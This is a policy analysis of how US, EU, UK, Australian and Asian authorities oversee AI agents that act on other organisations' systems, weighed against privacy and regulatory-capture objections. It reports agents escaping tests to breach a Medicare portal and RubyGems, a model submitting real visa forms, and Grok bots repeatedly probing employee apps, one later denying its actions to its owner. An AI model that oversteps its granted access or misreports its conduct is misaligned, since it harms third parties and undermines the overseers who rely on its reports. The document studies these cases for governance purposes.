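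The White House is bringing the centre under closer control. In October it planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to two presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry, while supporters expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a bill to write the centre into law passed the House science committee in June. A statute would make the centre more secure than the current arrangement, which each administration can change.

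Even a well-funded centre would learn little about agents from checking only the results of their tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way. The government still has no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

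### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
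2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and auditors.

The promise about hacking is unusual because it concerns what models do on other people's systems. But all four layers send information to the company's managers and directors rather than to a public body. If the accord had worked perfectly in June, OpenAI's board might have learned of the Medicare breach within days, while the Australian government could have remained unaware of it.

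The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord could still have some legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when companies broke public promises about privacy. It might argue that a company misled its customers by signing the accord and then ignoring it. That would be a new use of the law, and the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers.

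### The task force led by Jay Clayton

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a task force he announced on 4 October, is supposed to make sure companies keep these promises. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, also lead a working group on the accord.

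The task force is temporary. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), its 120 days began when it adopted its charter on 15 October, and would end on 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The task force's first case concerned visa applications submitted by an Anthropic model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that the task force then told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems.

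Michael is designing a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November he described progress on national reporting standards, but the task force has not published any. The government will still get its information from the companies once the standards are published.

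Clayton has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He expects the FTC and the Justice Department to enforce this, but existing law makes that difficult. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who access a computer intentionally. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent against a developer whose test agent escaped by accident.

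Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames AI safety as a national security matter, to be handled with discretion and secrecy. He said this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Incident reports might then reach security officials quickly but never reach the relevant regulator, such as one for hospitals or housing.

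### US cybersecurity bodies and the rules for federal agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises critical industries. Its budget is close to $3 billion a year, about 300 times CAISI's, though it lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. Its sensors check traffic to civilian agencies for signs of attack, and companies can report incidents to it. There is no public indication that these sensors flagged the 200,000 requests that agents sent to the Department of Education in June.

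CISA also publishes advice, including voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models, which it issued with NIST and the National Security Agency on 16 October. Earlier, US and allied cyber agencies published joint guidance on agents, which the law firm Crowell & Moring summarises in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. The guidance recommends giving agents as little access as possible, introducing them in stages, monitoring them and requiring a person's approval for risky actions. It is meant for organisations that adopt agents and gives much less help to a company whose website receives somebody else's agent.

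Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, began work in July. *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department use advanced AI to find flaws, avoid duplicate scanning and tell defenders which repairs are most urgent. Gold Eagle relies on existing powers and resources. It might have helped someone close the hole in a portal like Medicare's before an agent found it. But because it collects information about weak software, it would not show which agents had already used a flaw.

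A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget covers federal agencies' own AI. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and keep people involved. Most agencies must also publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The memorandum could apply to the AI behind America.gov, the federal services website that Trump unveiled in September, but it would not apply to a citizen's Dot that visited the site.

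### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has broader powers than any of the US bodies. It can demand documents, evaluate models and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office supervises the models, as well as AI systems that a company builds on its own model or that form part of a very large online platform. National authorities supervise other companies' systems.

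The AI Office oversees OpenAI's Dots because they run on OpenAI's own models. The national authority oversees a travel start-up's agent on the same model, even if it books the same hotels. Neither authority would have many rules to enforce against a booking agent, which is probably not high-risk. The main duty that already applies is transparency. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that certain systems must now tell people they are dealing with AI. This duty would not require an agent to sign its requests to a website.

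The office is short of staff. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that only around 35 of the office's roughly 145 employees supervise the most capable models, and that the job will probably need more than 150. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* puts the unit at 37 officials and reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Recruitment is slow because the Commission's pay scales cannot match AI companies' salaries. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, nearly three for each official in the unit.

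Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against assigning all of the unit's staff to hacking and loss of control just because those topics make headlines. The unit must also deal with risks such as mass manipulation, and each official who reads incident reports is one fewer working on those other risks.

### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their agents' break-ins. It sent two requests to each company and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that formal proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission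 was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

Several months after the break-ins, the Commission had to ask whether they had affected organisations in the EU, so it apparently could not find this out itself. It depended on companies that had strong reasons to answer carefully and on victims that might not know an agent had accessed their systems.

Reporting to the office has also been incomplete. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that a report from OpenAI is missing. It concerns an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code. The Commission evidently considers that incident reportable.

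The inquiries may help settle how far the AI Act applies to tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. It would then not have to decide whether an escaped test model counts as a product on the market. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies here, so a fine would probably end up in the EU's courts. The companies also have an ally in Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms.

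A finding against the companies might not change much about agents. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with a ban can reply that it has already shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators specify measures they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. Such a measure would directly address how tests are run, and inspectors could check it more easily than a general promise to manage risk.

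### The UK's AI Security Institute and digital regulators

The UK's AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, according to a comparison by the Associated Press. It tests advanced models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access. It has also studied agents already in circulation by examining 177,000 agent tools. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites this kind of evidence to report that half of downloaded agents are meant for unconstrained environments, and that most of those can do things like browse the web or control a computer. A public body can gather such data without access to anyone's logs, but download counts do not show what people did with the tools.

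Four regulators deal with companies that offer agents to the public. The ICO covers personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) covers consumer protection and competition, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers financial services, and Ofcom covers communications and online safety. They cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). One agent can concern all four. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming platform.

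The forum began with DRCF's discussion paper *The Future of Agentic AI* in March 2026, which does not set policy, according to PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here*. In October the four regulators issued a joint statement that existing law applies to agents, and on 16 November they published a joint letter on personal agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that companies have not consistently approached them early or openly. A lawyer's summary of the letter in Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) adds that companies should meet the legal requirements before launch and check again whenever the product changes.

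Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later, after regulators had obtained some concessions. Meta changed its consumer terms following talks with the CMA. Seers, in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*, reports that the British version, unlike the American one, cannot see bank balances, investments or mortgages. Meta will add bank connections only after talking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Sarah Cardell, who runs the CMA, said in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that her staff now need to examine how Muse works in practice.

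Meta also agreed to report to the ICO as the product develops. This is the closest any regulator has come to having an ongoing source of information about a widely used personal agent. The arrangement is voluntary and covers one company, and neither side has published what the reports will contain. If they cover only privacy settings and complaints, the ICO will learn little from them about what Muse does on other companies' websites. The ICO could ask for more, since it can compel answers about personal data.

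The regulators have considerable powers within their fields. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the FCA can stop an unlicensed firm from offering regulated services. But an agent that probes a university's server without touching personal data or harming a consumer may not concern any of the four regulators. If the university noticed, the police and the National Cyber Security Centre would deal with it as an ordinary intrusion.

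Ministers have also written to 19 regulators, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on it every year, according to DSIT and DBT's *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. The plans will describe what the regulators do, and companies are not obliged to send them data on agents. Loosemore knows of no published government position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. Without one, a British tax or benefits office would have to decide for itself which agents to admit and what to record about them.

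### Australia's institute and planned regulator

Australia's AI Safety Institute opened in 2026 with A$29.9 million in funding. It advises government and cannot compel companies. Its first publication, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned from the nonprofit Gradient Institute, covers agents that cross organisational boundaries. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations govern them under shared arrangements, or the agents meet in the open with no common governance. For each risk, the study identifies who could apply a control and which controls nobody can currently apply.

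The Medicare breach was a clear example of the third setting. Services Australia heard about it a month later. The Australian Signals Directorate could investigate the portal, but no Australian body had a routine power to question OpenAI about its test agents.

The government now plans a dedicated AI regulator as well as the reporting law it intends to introduce in 2027. Until parliament passes legislation, the regulator has no settled powers, staff or budget. In a case like Medicare, its usefulness would depend mostly on whether it could demand records from a developer with no servers in Australia. Such a developer would have good reason to comply if it had many Australian customers, but could ignore the regulator if it had none.

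### Singapore, China and Japan

Singapore's two sets of guidance on agents are voluntary and address the organisations that deploy them. Neither gives the authorities regular data about what agents do.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has more control. Companies must register public generative AI services and pass a security assessment, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Otsuka and colleagues also list draft rules on virtual humans that would forbid using them to get past identity checks. That ban would apply to an AI system acting against another company's defences, but it covers only one technique.

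Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no binding obligations. Companies can follow government guidelines and publish answers to a reporting framework that the G7 developed. These answers describe a company's policies, so they would not alert Japanese officials to a break-in.

### What the frameworks cover

| Framework | Models before release | An organisation's own AI | Agents on other people's systems |
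|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary reviews | Yes | No | No |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes, the signatories' | A promise that models will not hack, which companies and their auditors check |
| US memorandum on federal AI | No | Yes, agencies' | No |
| Allied cyber guidance | No | Yes | Only as advice on limiting access |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Disputed for internal research | Through risk duties and reports of serious incidents |
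| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Yes | Yes | In listed uses only |
| UK regulators' statement and letter | Yes, for personal agents | No | Where consumer, data or financial law applies |
| Singapore's guidance | Yes | Yes | As voluntary advice to deployers |
| China's AI rules | Yes | Public services only | Labels on content; a draft rule on identity checks |

The first two columns are easy to fill because they cover things a government can locate, such as a company about to release a model or a department about to use one. An agent's visit to a website run by someone else involves at least two organisations, and a rule for one does not make the other record its side. General laws against hacking, fraud and data misuse do apply in the last column, but enforcement normally starts with a complaint, so it depends on somebody noticing what happened.

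Most frameworks are also designed to oversee large developers. Matias and Zhang point to a worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June. It used publicly available models running locally and changed its strategy as it spread between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, there might be no company for CAISSI or the AI Office to question. Cybersecurity agencies would have to find it through the effects on its victims.

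### An agent from one country on a system in another

Suppose a travel start-up in Estonia runs its booking agent on an OpenAI model. While comparing prices, the agent guesses a staff password at a hotel in Japan and copies the guest list. Several authorities could each take part of the case:

- Japanese police can investigate because the hotel's computers are in Japan. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, so the police can ask Estonia to preserve the start-up's records and later to hand them over.
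- Japan's data protection authority would expect the hotel to report the leak. It would have little influence over a start-up with no business in Japan.
- Estonia's data protection authority probably has the strongest hold on the start-up. EU data protection law covers an EU company's handling of personal data, even if the people concerned live elsewhere.
- Estonia's AI authority supervises the agent under the AI Act but has few duties to enforce.
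- The EU's AI Office can question OpenAI about its model. The start-up's agent is outside its remit.
- US authorities would have little reason to act, since neither the hotel nor the start-up is American. OpenAI may hold no record of the run in any case.

None of them would be responsible for the whole case, and all would have to wait for the hotel to notice. In the Medicare case the chain was shorter, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer. Australian police could have treated the breach as a crime, but would have faced the same problem of intent as US prosecutors. The AI Office could have asked OpenAI about the breach as evidence of how the model behaves, even though no European organisation was involved.

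It is no clearer who pays. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The hotel could sue the start-up for negligence but would need to prove that it had been careless. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and removes the need to prove fault, but only individuals can claim under it, so neither the Japanese hotel nor Hugging Face could use it. Manufacturers can also argue that a product left their control against their will. Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, asks in Soares' article whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the provider did to prevent it.

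Governments themselves are rarely liable, because under international law a state is normally responsible for a private company's acts only if it directed or controlled them. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights. States disagree on how far this obliges them to police computer networks. Because the rule requires knowledge, it currently protects a government that did not know about an escaped agent.

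### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security could help authorities exchange information across borders. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

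Services Australia lacked shared alerts between August and September, but the Paris Call would not have set a deadline for OpenAI to send one. It also does not define what counts as serious. Canada signed, but the failed attempts on its national library in the spring might still have fallen below the threshold. Because the largest AI companies' home government is outside the agreement, signatories will still have to use the slower legal routes for records they cannot get from a company.

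The second initiative is broader and less developed. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A UN framework could include countries whose systems agents visit but which have no leverage over large AI companies because none are based there. It could also settle which government a developer must notify when its agent enters a system abroad. Nearly 200 states are unlikely to agree on binding duties within a year, particularly if the United States and China resist oversight of their companies.

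Even a much smaller agreement would help. The Budapest Convention requires each member to keep a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests about computer crime. Governments could give each contact point a public address for developers and promise that somebody would read the messages. Australian officials might then have read OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal on the day it arrived.

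## Whether authorities should monitor agents

A contact point would receive only what companies chose to send. Some people want authorities to go further and monitor agents directly, or require companies to do so under public supervision. Others expect such a system to do more harm than the agents do. The two sides often mean different things by monitoring. The word can refer to a state copy of everyone's agent logs, a duty on companies to keep records, or government tests of new models, and an argument against one may not apply to the others.

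### The case for public monitoring

People harmed by an agent often cannot see that one was involved. ITWeb reports that OpenAI has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. A user whose picture ended up on such a site would have had no reason to look for it there. Even an agent's owner may get a false account. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried and failed 31 times in five days to reach apps on employee accounts at NewCore. One owner told a bot four times not to act on its own, and the bot later denied what it had done. NewCore sells security for agents, so it has an interest in such stories. Still, a stranger whose website the bot had visited would have known even less than its owner.

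Chan and colleagues compare visibility into agents with the ways people already check those who act for them. Employers supervise staff, shareholders read audits, and citizens can request government records. They add that many agents may run on the same model and therefore share its flaws. If a model misread one line of a tax form, thousands of people's agents would make the same error. Each person would see a single mistake, so only someone who could compare the cases would find the common cause.

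Companies also learn of incidents late and choose what to disclose, as in the Medicare case. Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research firm World Wide Worx, told ITWeb that companies policing themselves were the "wolf guarding the henhouse". More than 20 US state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants mandatory incident reports and an emergency power to restrict AI services that go rogue. The centre has collected 1,600 cases, all from public reports, according to PhoneArena.

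These arguments are good reasons for someone outside the company to have information, but they don't show that a government needs it continuously or about every user.

### Surveillance of the people behind the agents

An agent's log describes its user and often other people too. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* summarises tests that Reuters ran with the messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Meta's Muse could retrieve Signal messages even though the user had never connected the two apps. It did this by reading notifications on Android and taking screenshots on a Mac. The tests did not reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse uses only the permissions users grant, and that some complaints from Meta employees involved things the AI had made up.

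This case offers arguments for and against monitoring. Meta's staff had complained internally, but the public learned of the problem from journalists, which supports outside oversight. Yet anyone who collected Muse's logs might also obtain messages from people who had never used Muse.

Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane* relays a Politico interview in which Udbhav Tiwari, who works on strategy at Signal, warns that governments could ask technology companies for data that agents have collected, and would no longer need to break encryption or plant spyware. Itxaso Dominguez de Olazabal of the digital rights network EDRi wants strict limits on the data agents can reach, which would leave less for companies and authorities to misuse.

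US civil liberties groups have made similar arguments about older forms of surveillance. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications in bulk, including those with Americans, and search them without a warrant. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation points out in Salon's *AI is raising the stakes in the government surveillance debate* (2026) that a person once had to read what the agencies collected, but a computer can now do it. That labour used to limit surveillance. At 200 agent logs a day each, 100 analysts would need about 960 years to read the 7 billion runs that OpenAI's models reviewed within months.

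Surveillance systems also tend to acquire new uses. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, argues for the libertarian Cato Institute that Flock, which promised to read licence plates, has built a tool that can track dissenters. Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over because AI algorithms deem their driving patterns* reports the ACLU's finding that police have stopped drivers because software flagged their journeys as suspicious. The ACLU's Jay Stanley expects such software to flag far more innocent people than wrongdoers. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes for the ACLU of Massachusetts that protesters, immigrants and people seeking reproductive healthcare face particularly intense monitoring. The tasks their agents carry out could also expose them.

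A government may not need a monitoring law to see what agents do. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* that US agencies already buy browsing and location data from brokers. Unless the law forbids it, the agencies could buy agent data the same way. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has warned that AI can assemble such scattered data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

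The surveillance objection is strongest against bulk collection. It is weak against access to a developer's test runs, which involve no customers, or to a single run with a judge's approval. But requiring companies to keep everyone's logs for such requests creates a store of data that a later government could search more freely. How much that matters depends on whether the legal limits on access would last.

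### Regulatory capture and concentrated control

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he argues that the two companies can slow down without anyone's permission and that they want an approval process that overrides product liability. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he called a proposed federal testing body a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences.

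After the November elections, Sacks predicted that Democrats would use the power to approve models to build a "surveillance and censorship state". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) supports him, but the Democratic plans it lists concern testing, liability and the power to stop dangerous models, not what people may say. His prediction is about officials abusing the power to approve models, so it has little bearing on a rule that only requires companies to report break-ins.

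The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would stifle new companies. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has described the labs' safety campaign as a moat against competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. The American Conservative article also points to funding and family ties between the evaluator METR and Anthropic's leadership, though METR's criticism of Anthropic's public risk report is some evidence that it is not biased towards the company.

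Whatever the companies' motives, the effect on competition depends on the rule. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 0.01% of turnover for a company with $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with $10 million. Licences, bonds and resident evaluators all have fixed costs like this. A duty to report break-ins costs almost nothing in a year without any, and the US state reporting laws already exempt companies that don't train very large models.

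Control can also become concentrated in government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses a White House request that Anthropic stop expanding access to its Mythos model. It agrees that private companies should not decide alone how to release such a model, but objects that the White House had no specific legal authority and no stated thresholds. Monitoring that relies on informal requests would have the same defect, because no law would define what data officials may request or when they must delete it.

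### Companies that check themselves

The signatories of the White House accord hold that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump told reporters the companies would be "policing each other". Not all the signatories think this is enough. Amodei signed but wants legislation, and *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the accord allows for later laws.

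There is a serious case for letting AI companies check their own agents. They already have the logs, understand their models and can stop an agent at once, and no customer data has to leave their servers. Sacks adds that companies face heavy liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them. Suppose a developer could prevent $10 million of damage to strangers by spending $1 million on searching its logs. If victims trace 5% of the damage to the developer, its expected liability is $500,000, so skipping the search is cheaper. If they trace half, its expected liability is $5 million, so searching is cheaper. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that whoever releases an agent should be responsible for it, as an owner is for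 a dog that bites. Someone bitten by a dog can usually see the dog, but most of the organisations that agents visited in 2026 could not tell whose agents they were. These organisations were also not OpenAI's customers, so they could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

### Duties that rise with risk, and audits of companies' monitoring

One compromise puts heavier duties on riskier agents, as the EU does with its high-risk category. But the agents that tried to hack public websites were answering ordinary questions, so a risk scale based on subject matter would have rated them harmless. The scale would also have to include what an agent can reach, such as the open internet or saved passwords, and whether the developer has switched off the usual safeguards.

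Authorities could also monitor the product instead of its users. Under the voluntary scheme that Meta accepted in Britain, the regulator will examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). None of that obviously requires the regulator to read the tasks people give Muse.

Amodei wants companies to do the monitoring and outsiders to check it. His principles for legislation, published in November, would require public disclosure of serious incidents, evaluators inside the companies, and tests by government agencies or bodies they license. The Hot Air blog post *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) lists these principles and dismisses them as self-serving, arguing that the likely evaluators are too close to Anthropic. A government could meet that objection by choosing the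 evaluators itself.

An auditor could also test a company's monitoring without seeing customers' records. It could use test agents to attempt 100 staged break-ins on decoy sites, then count how many the company noticed. If the company caught 60, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably lie between 50% and 70%.

### Strengthening the targets

Others would put the effort into making society harder to harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they think defences that depend on controlling the models will not be enough.

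*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay on the AI as Normal Technology site, argues that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, the more it acts on harms that have not happened, restricts people who would not cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The essay is mainly about restrictions on releasing models, but the test also fits monitoring. An executive order creating a state copy of all agent logs would have all three features, while giving authorities access to the logs of one run after a break-in, under an ordinary statute and with a judge's approval, would have none.

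The One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarises a framework by Bernardi and colleagues that divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For a power grid, that might mean preventing an attack, withstanding it, and being able to restart afterwards. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) propose a resilience agenda for US critical infrastructure, where they think AI adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

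Stronger defences have a large advantage over monitoring, because they work whoever the attacker is. If Services Australia had repaired its portal, the repair would have kept out OpenAI's agent, a self-hosted agent and a human hacker, without recording what people use their agents for.

But resilience is a loose term. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* found that more than 50 experts could not entirely agree on a definition, although the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. Relying on resilience also shifts the burden of protection from the company whose agent misbehaves to the people whose sites it visits, and some of them, such as a teacher with an old class wiki, will not hire security staff. Security fixes do not stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has, for example by unfairly rejecting job applicants. Defenders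 also need to know which weaknesses agents are exploiting, so even a strategy built on resilience needs some incident reports.

Kapoor and colleagues want resilience to be part of a broad portfolio of defences. Governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because, they suggest, acting against AI companies is easier to justify than changing society at large.

### Four aims of monitoring

Whether monitoring is justified depends on what it is for.

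| Aim | Does monitoring work? | Privacy cost | Less intrusive means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Yes, for hosted agents | Very low if companies send only noisy totals | Company counts, household surveys |
| Accountability after harm | Yes, if the records still exist and lead to someone | Low for each request, higher if companies must keep everyone's logs | Access to one run, with identifying details kept longer than content |
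| Early warning | Well for mass attacks, poorly for single intrusions | Moderate; technical traces usually suffice | Break-in reports, searches of test runs, repairs to weak sites |
| Catching malicious users | Poorly against careful ones | Very high, because officials would need to read content | Providers' abuse checks, decoys, warrants against suspects |

Compiling statistics doesn't require seeing any individual's log. Current incident counts are poor because they lack the number of agent runs, which is needed to calculate a rate. If incidents doubled in a year while runs grew tenfold, the rate would have fallen by 80%. The counts also evidently cover different things, since ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, against the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 1,600. A statistics office could also ask households whether they run agents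 at home, which would cover agents that no company can count.

Ordinary legal powers already allow some accountability after harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, and California is one of a dozen states now suing it. The Federal Trade Commission disclosed its own investigation of AI companies on 30 September, according to AI Central. These actions did not require standing government access to logs, but someone had to notice the incidents, and the records had to still exist when investigators asked for them.

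A public body is most useful for early warning, because it can compare traces from several companies, usually without reading users' instructions. A government scan of all traffic would mostly produce false alarms if used to look for a single quiet intrusion like the one in Australia. Requiring developers to search their own test runs would be more likely to find such an intrusion.

The case for monitoring is weakest when the aim is to catch malicious users. They are rare, the careful ones can use private hardware, and finding the rest means examining everyone's instructions. The main counterargument is that the harm could be severe. Chan and colleagues worry that agents could eventually help untrained people develop biological or chemical weapons. Someone who thinks one such attack could kill thousands may accept a system that misses most offenders and inconveniences many innocent people,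 though someone who mainly expects fraud probably won't. AI as Normal Technology argues that controlling access to advanced capabilities gains a few months at most. Monitoring hosted agents would face a similar limit.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

| Argument | What evidence could test | What rests on values |
|---|---|---|
| Companies cannot be left to check themselves | How many break-ins they find and report unprompted | Who may decide what risks strangers should run |
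| Agent records amount to surveillance | How often officials misuse or repurpose comparable data | Whether a record that nobody reads is already an intrusion |
| Rules entrench large companies | Compliance costs by company size | How much competition to give up for safety |
| Determined offenders will escape | Whether attackers move to private hardware when checks tighten | Whether lawful users should bear costs to catch a few offenders |
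| Strengthen targets first | Whether owners can repair sites faster than agents find flaws | Whether the agent's developer or its potential victims should pay |

Some opponents in this debate partly agree. Sacks and Schneier would both make companies liable for what their products do, though Sacks proposes this as an alternative to an approval process. Amodei and the civil liberties groups both fear AI that sifts bulk data on citizens, yet Amodei wants far more government involvement in AI than Sacks does. Evidence that companies report nearly all their break-ins would weaken the case for public monitoring, but it would not persuade someone who objects in principle to companies deciding what the public may know.

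The hardest value question is what authorities should do before the evidence arrives. AI as Normal Technology would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people in advance. Supporters of monitoring can answer that if a company never keeps a log, nobody can recover it later. But a log that is kept can leak, and a leak can't be undone. For developers' test runs, losing the evidence is clearly the greater risk. For a personal agent's log of a user's medical appointments and messages, many people would fear a leak more.
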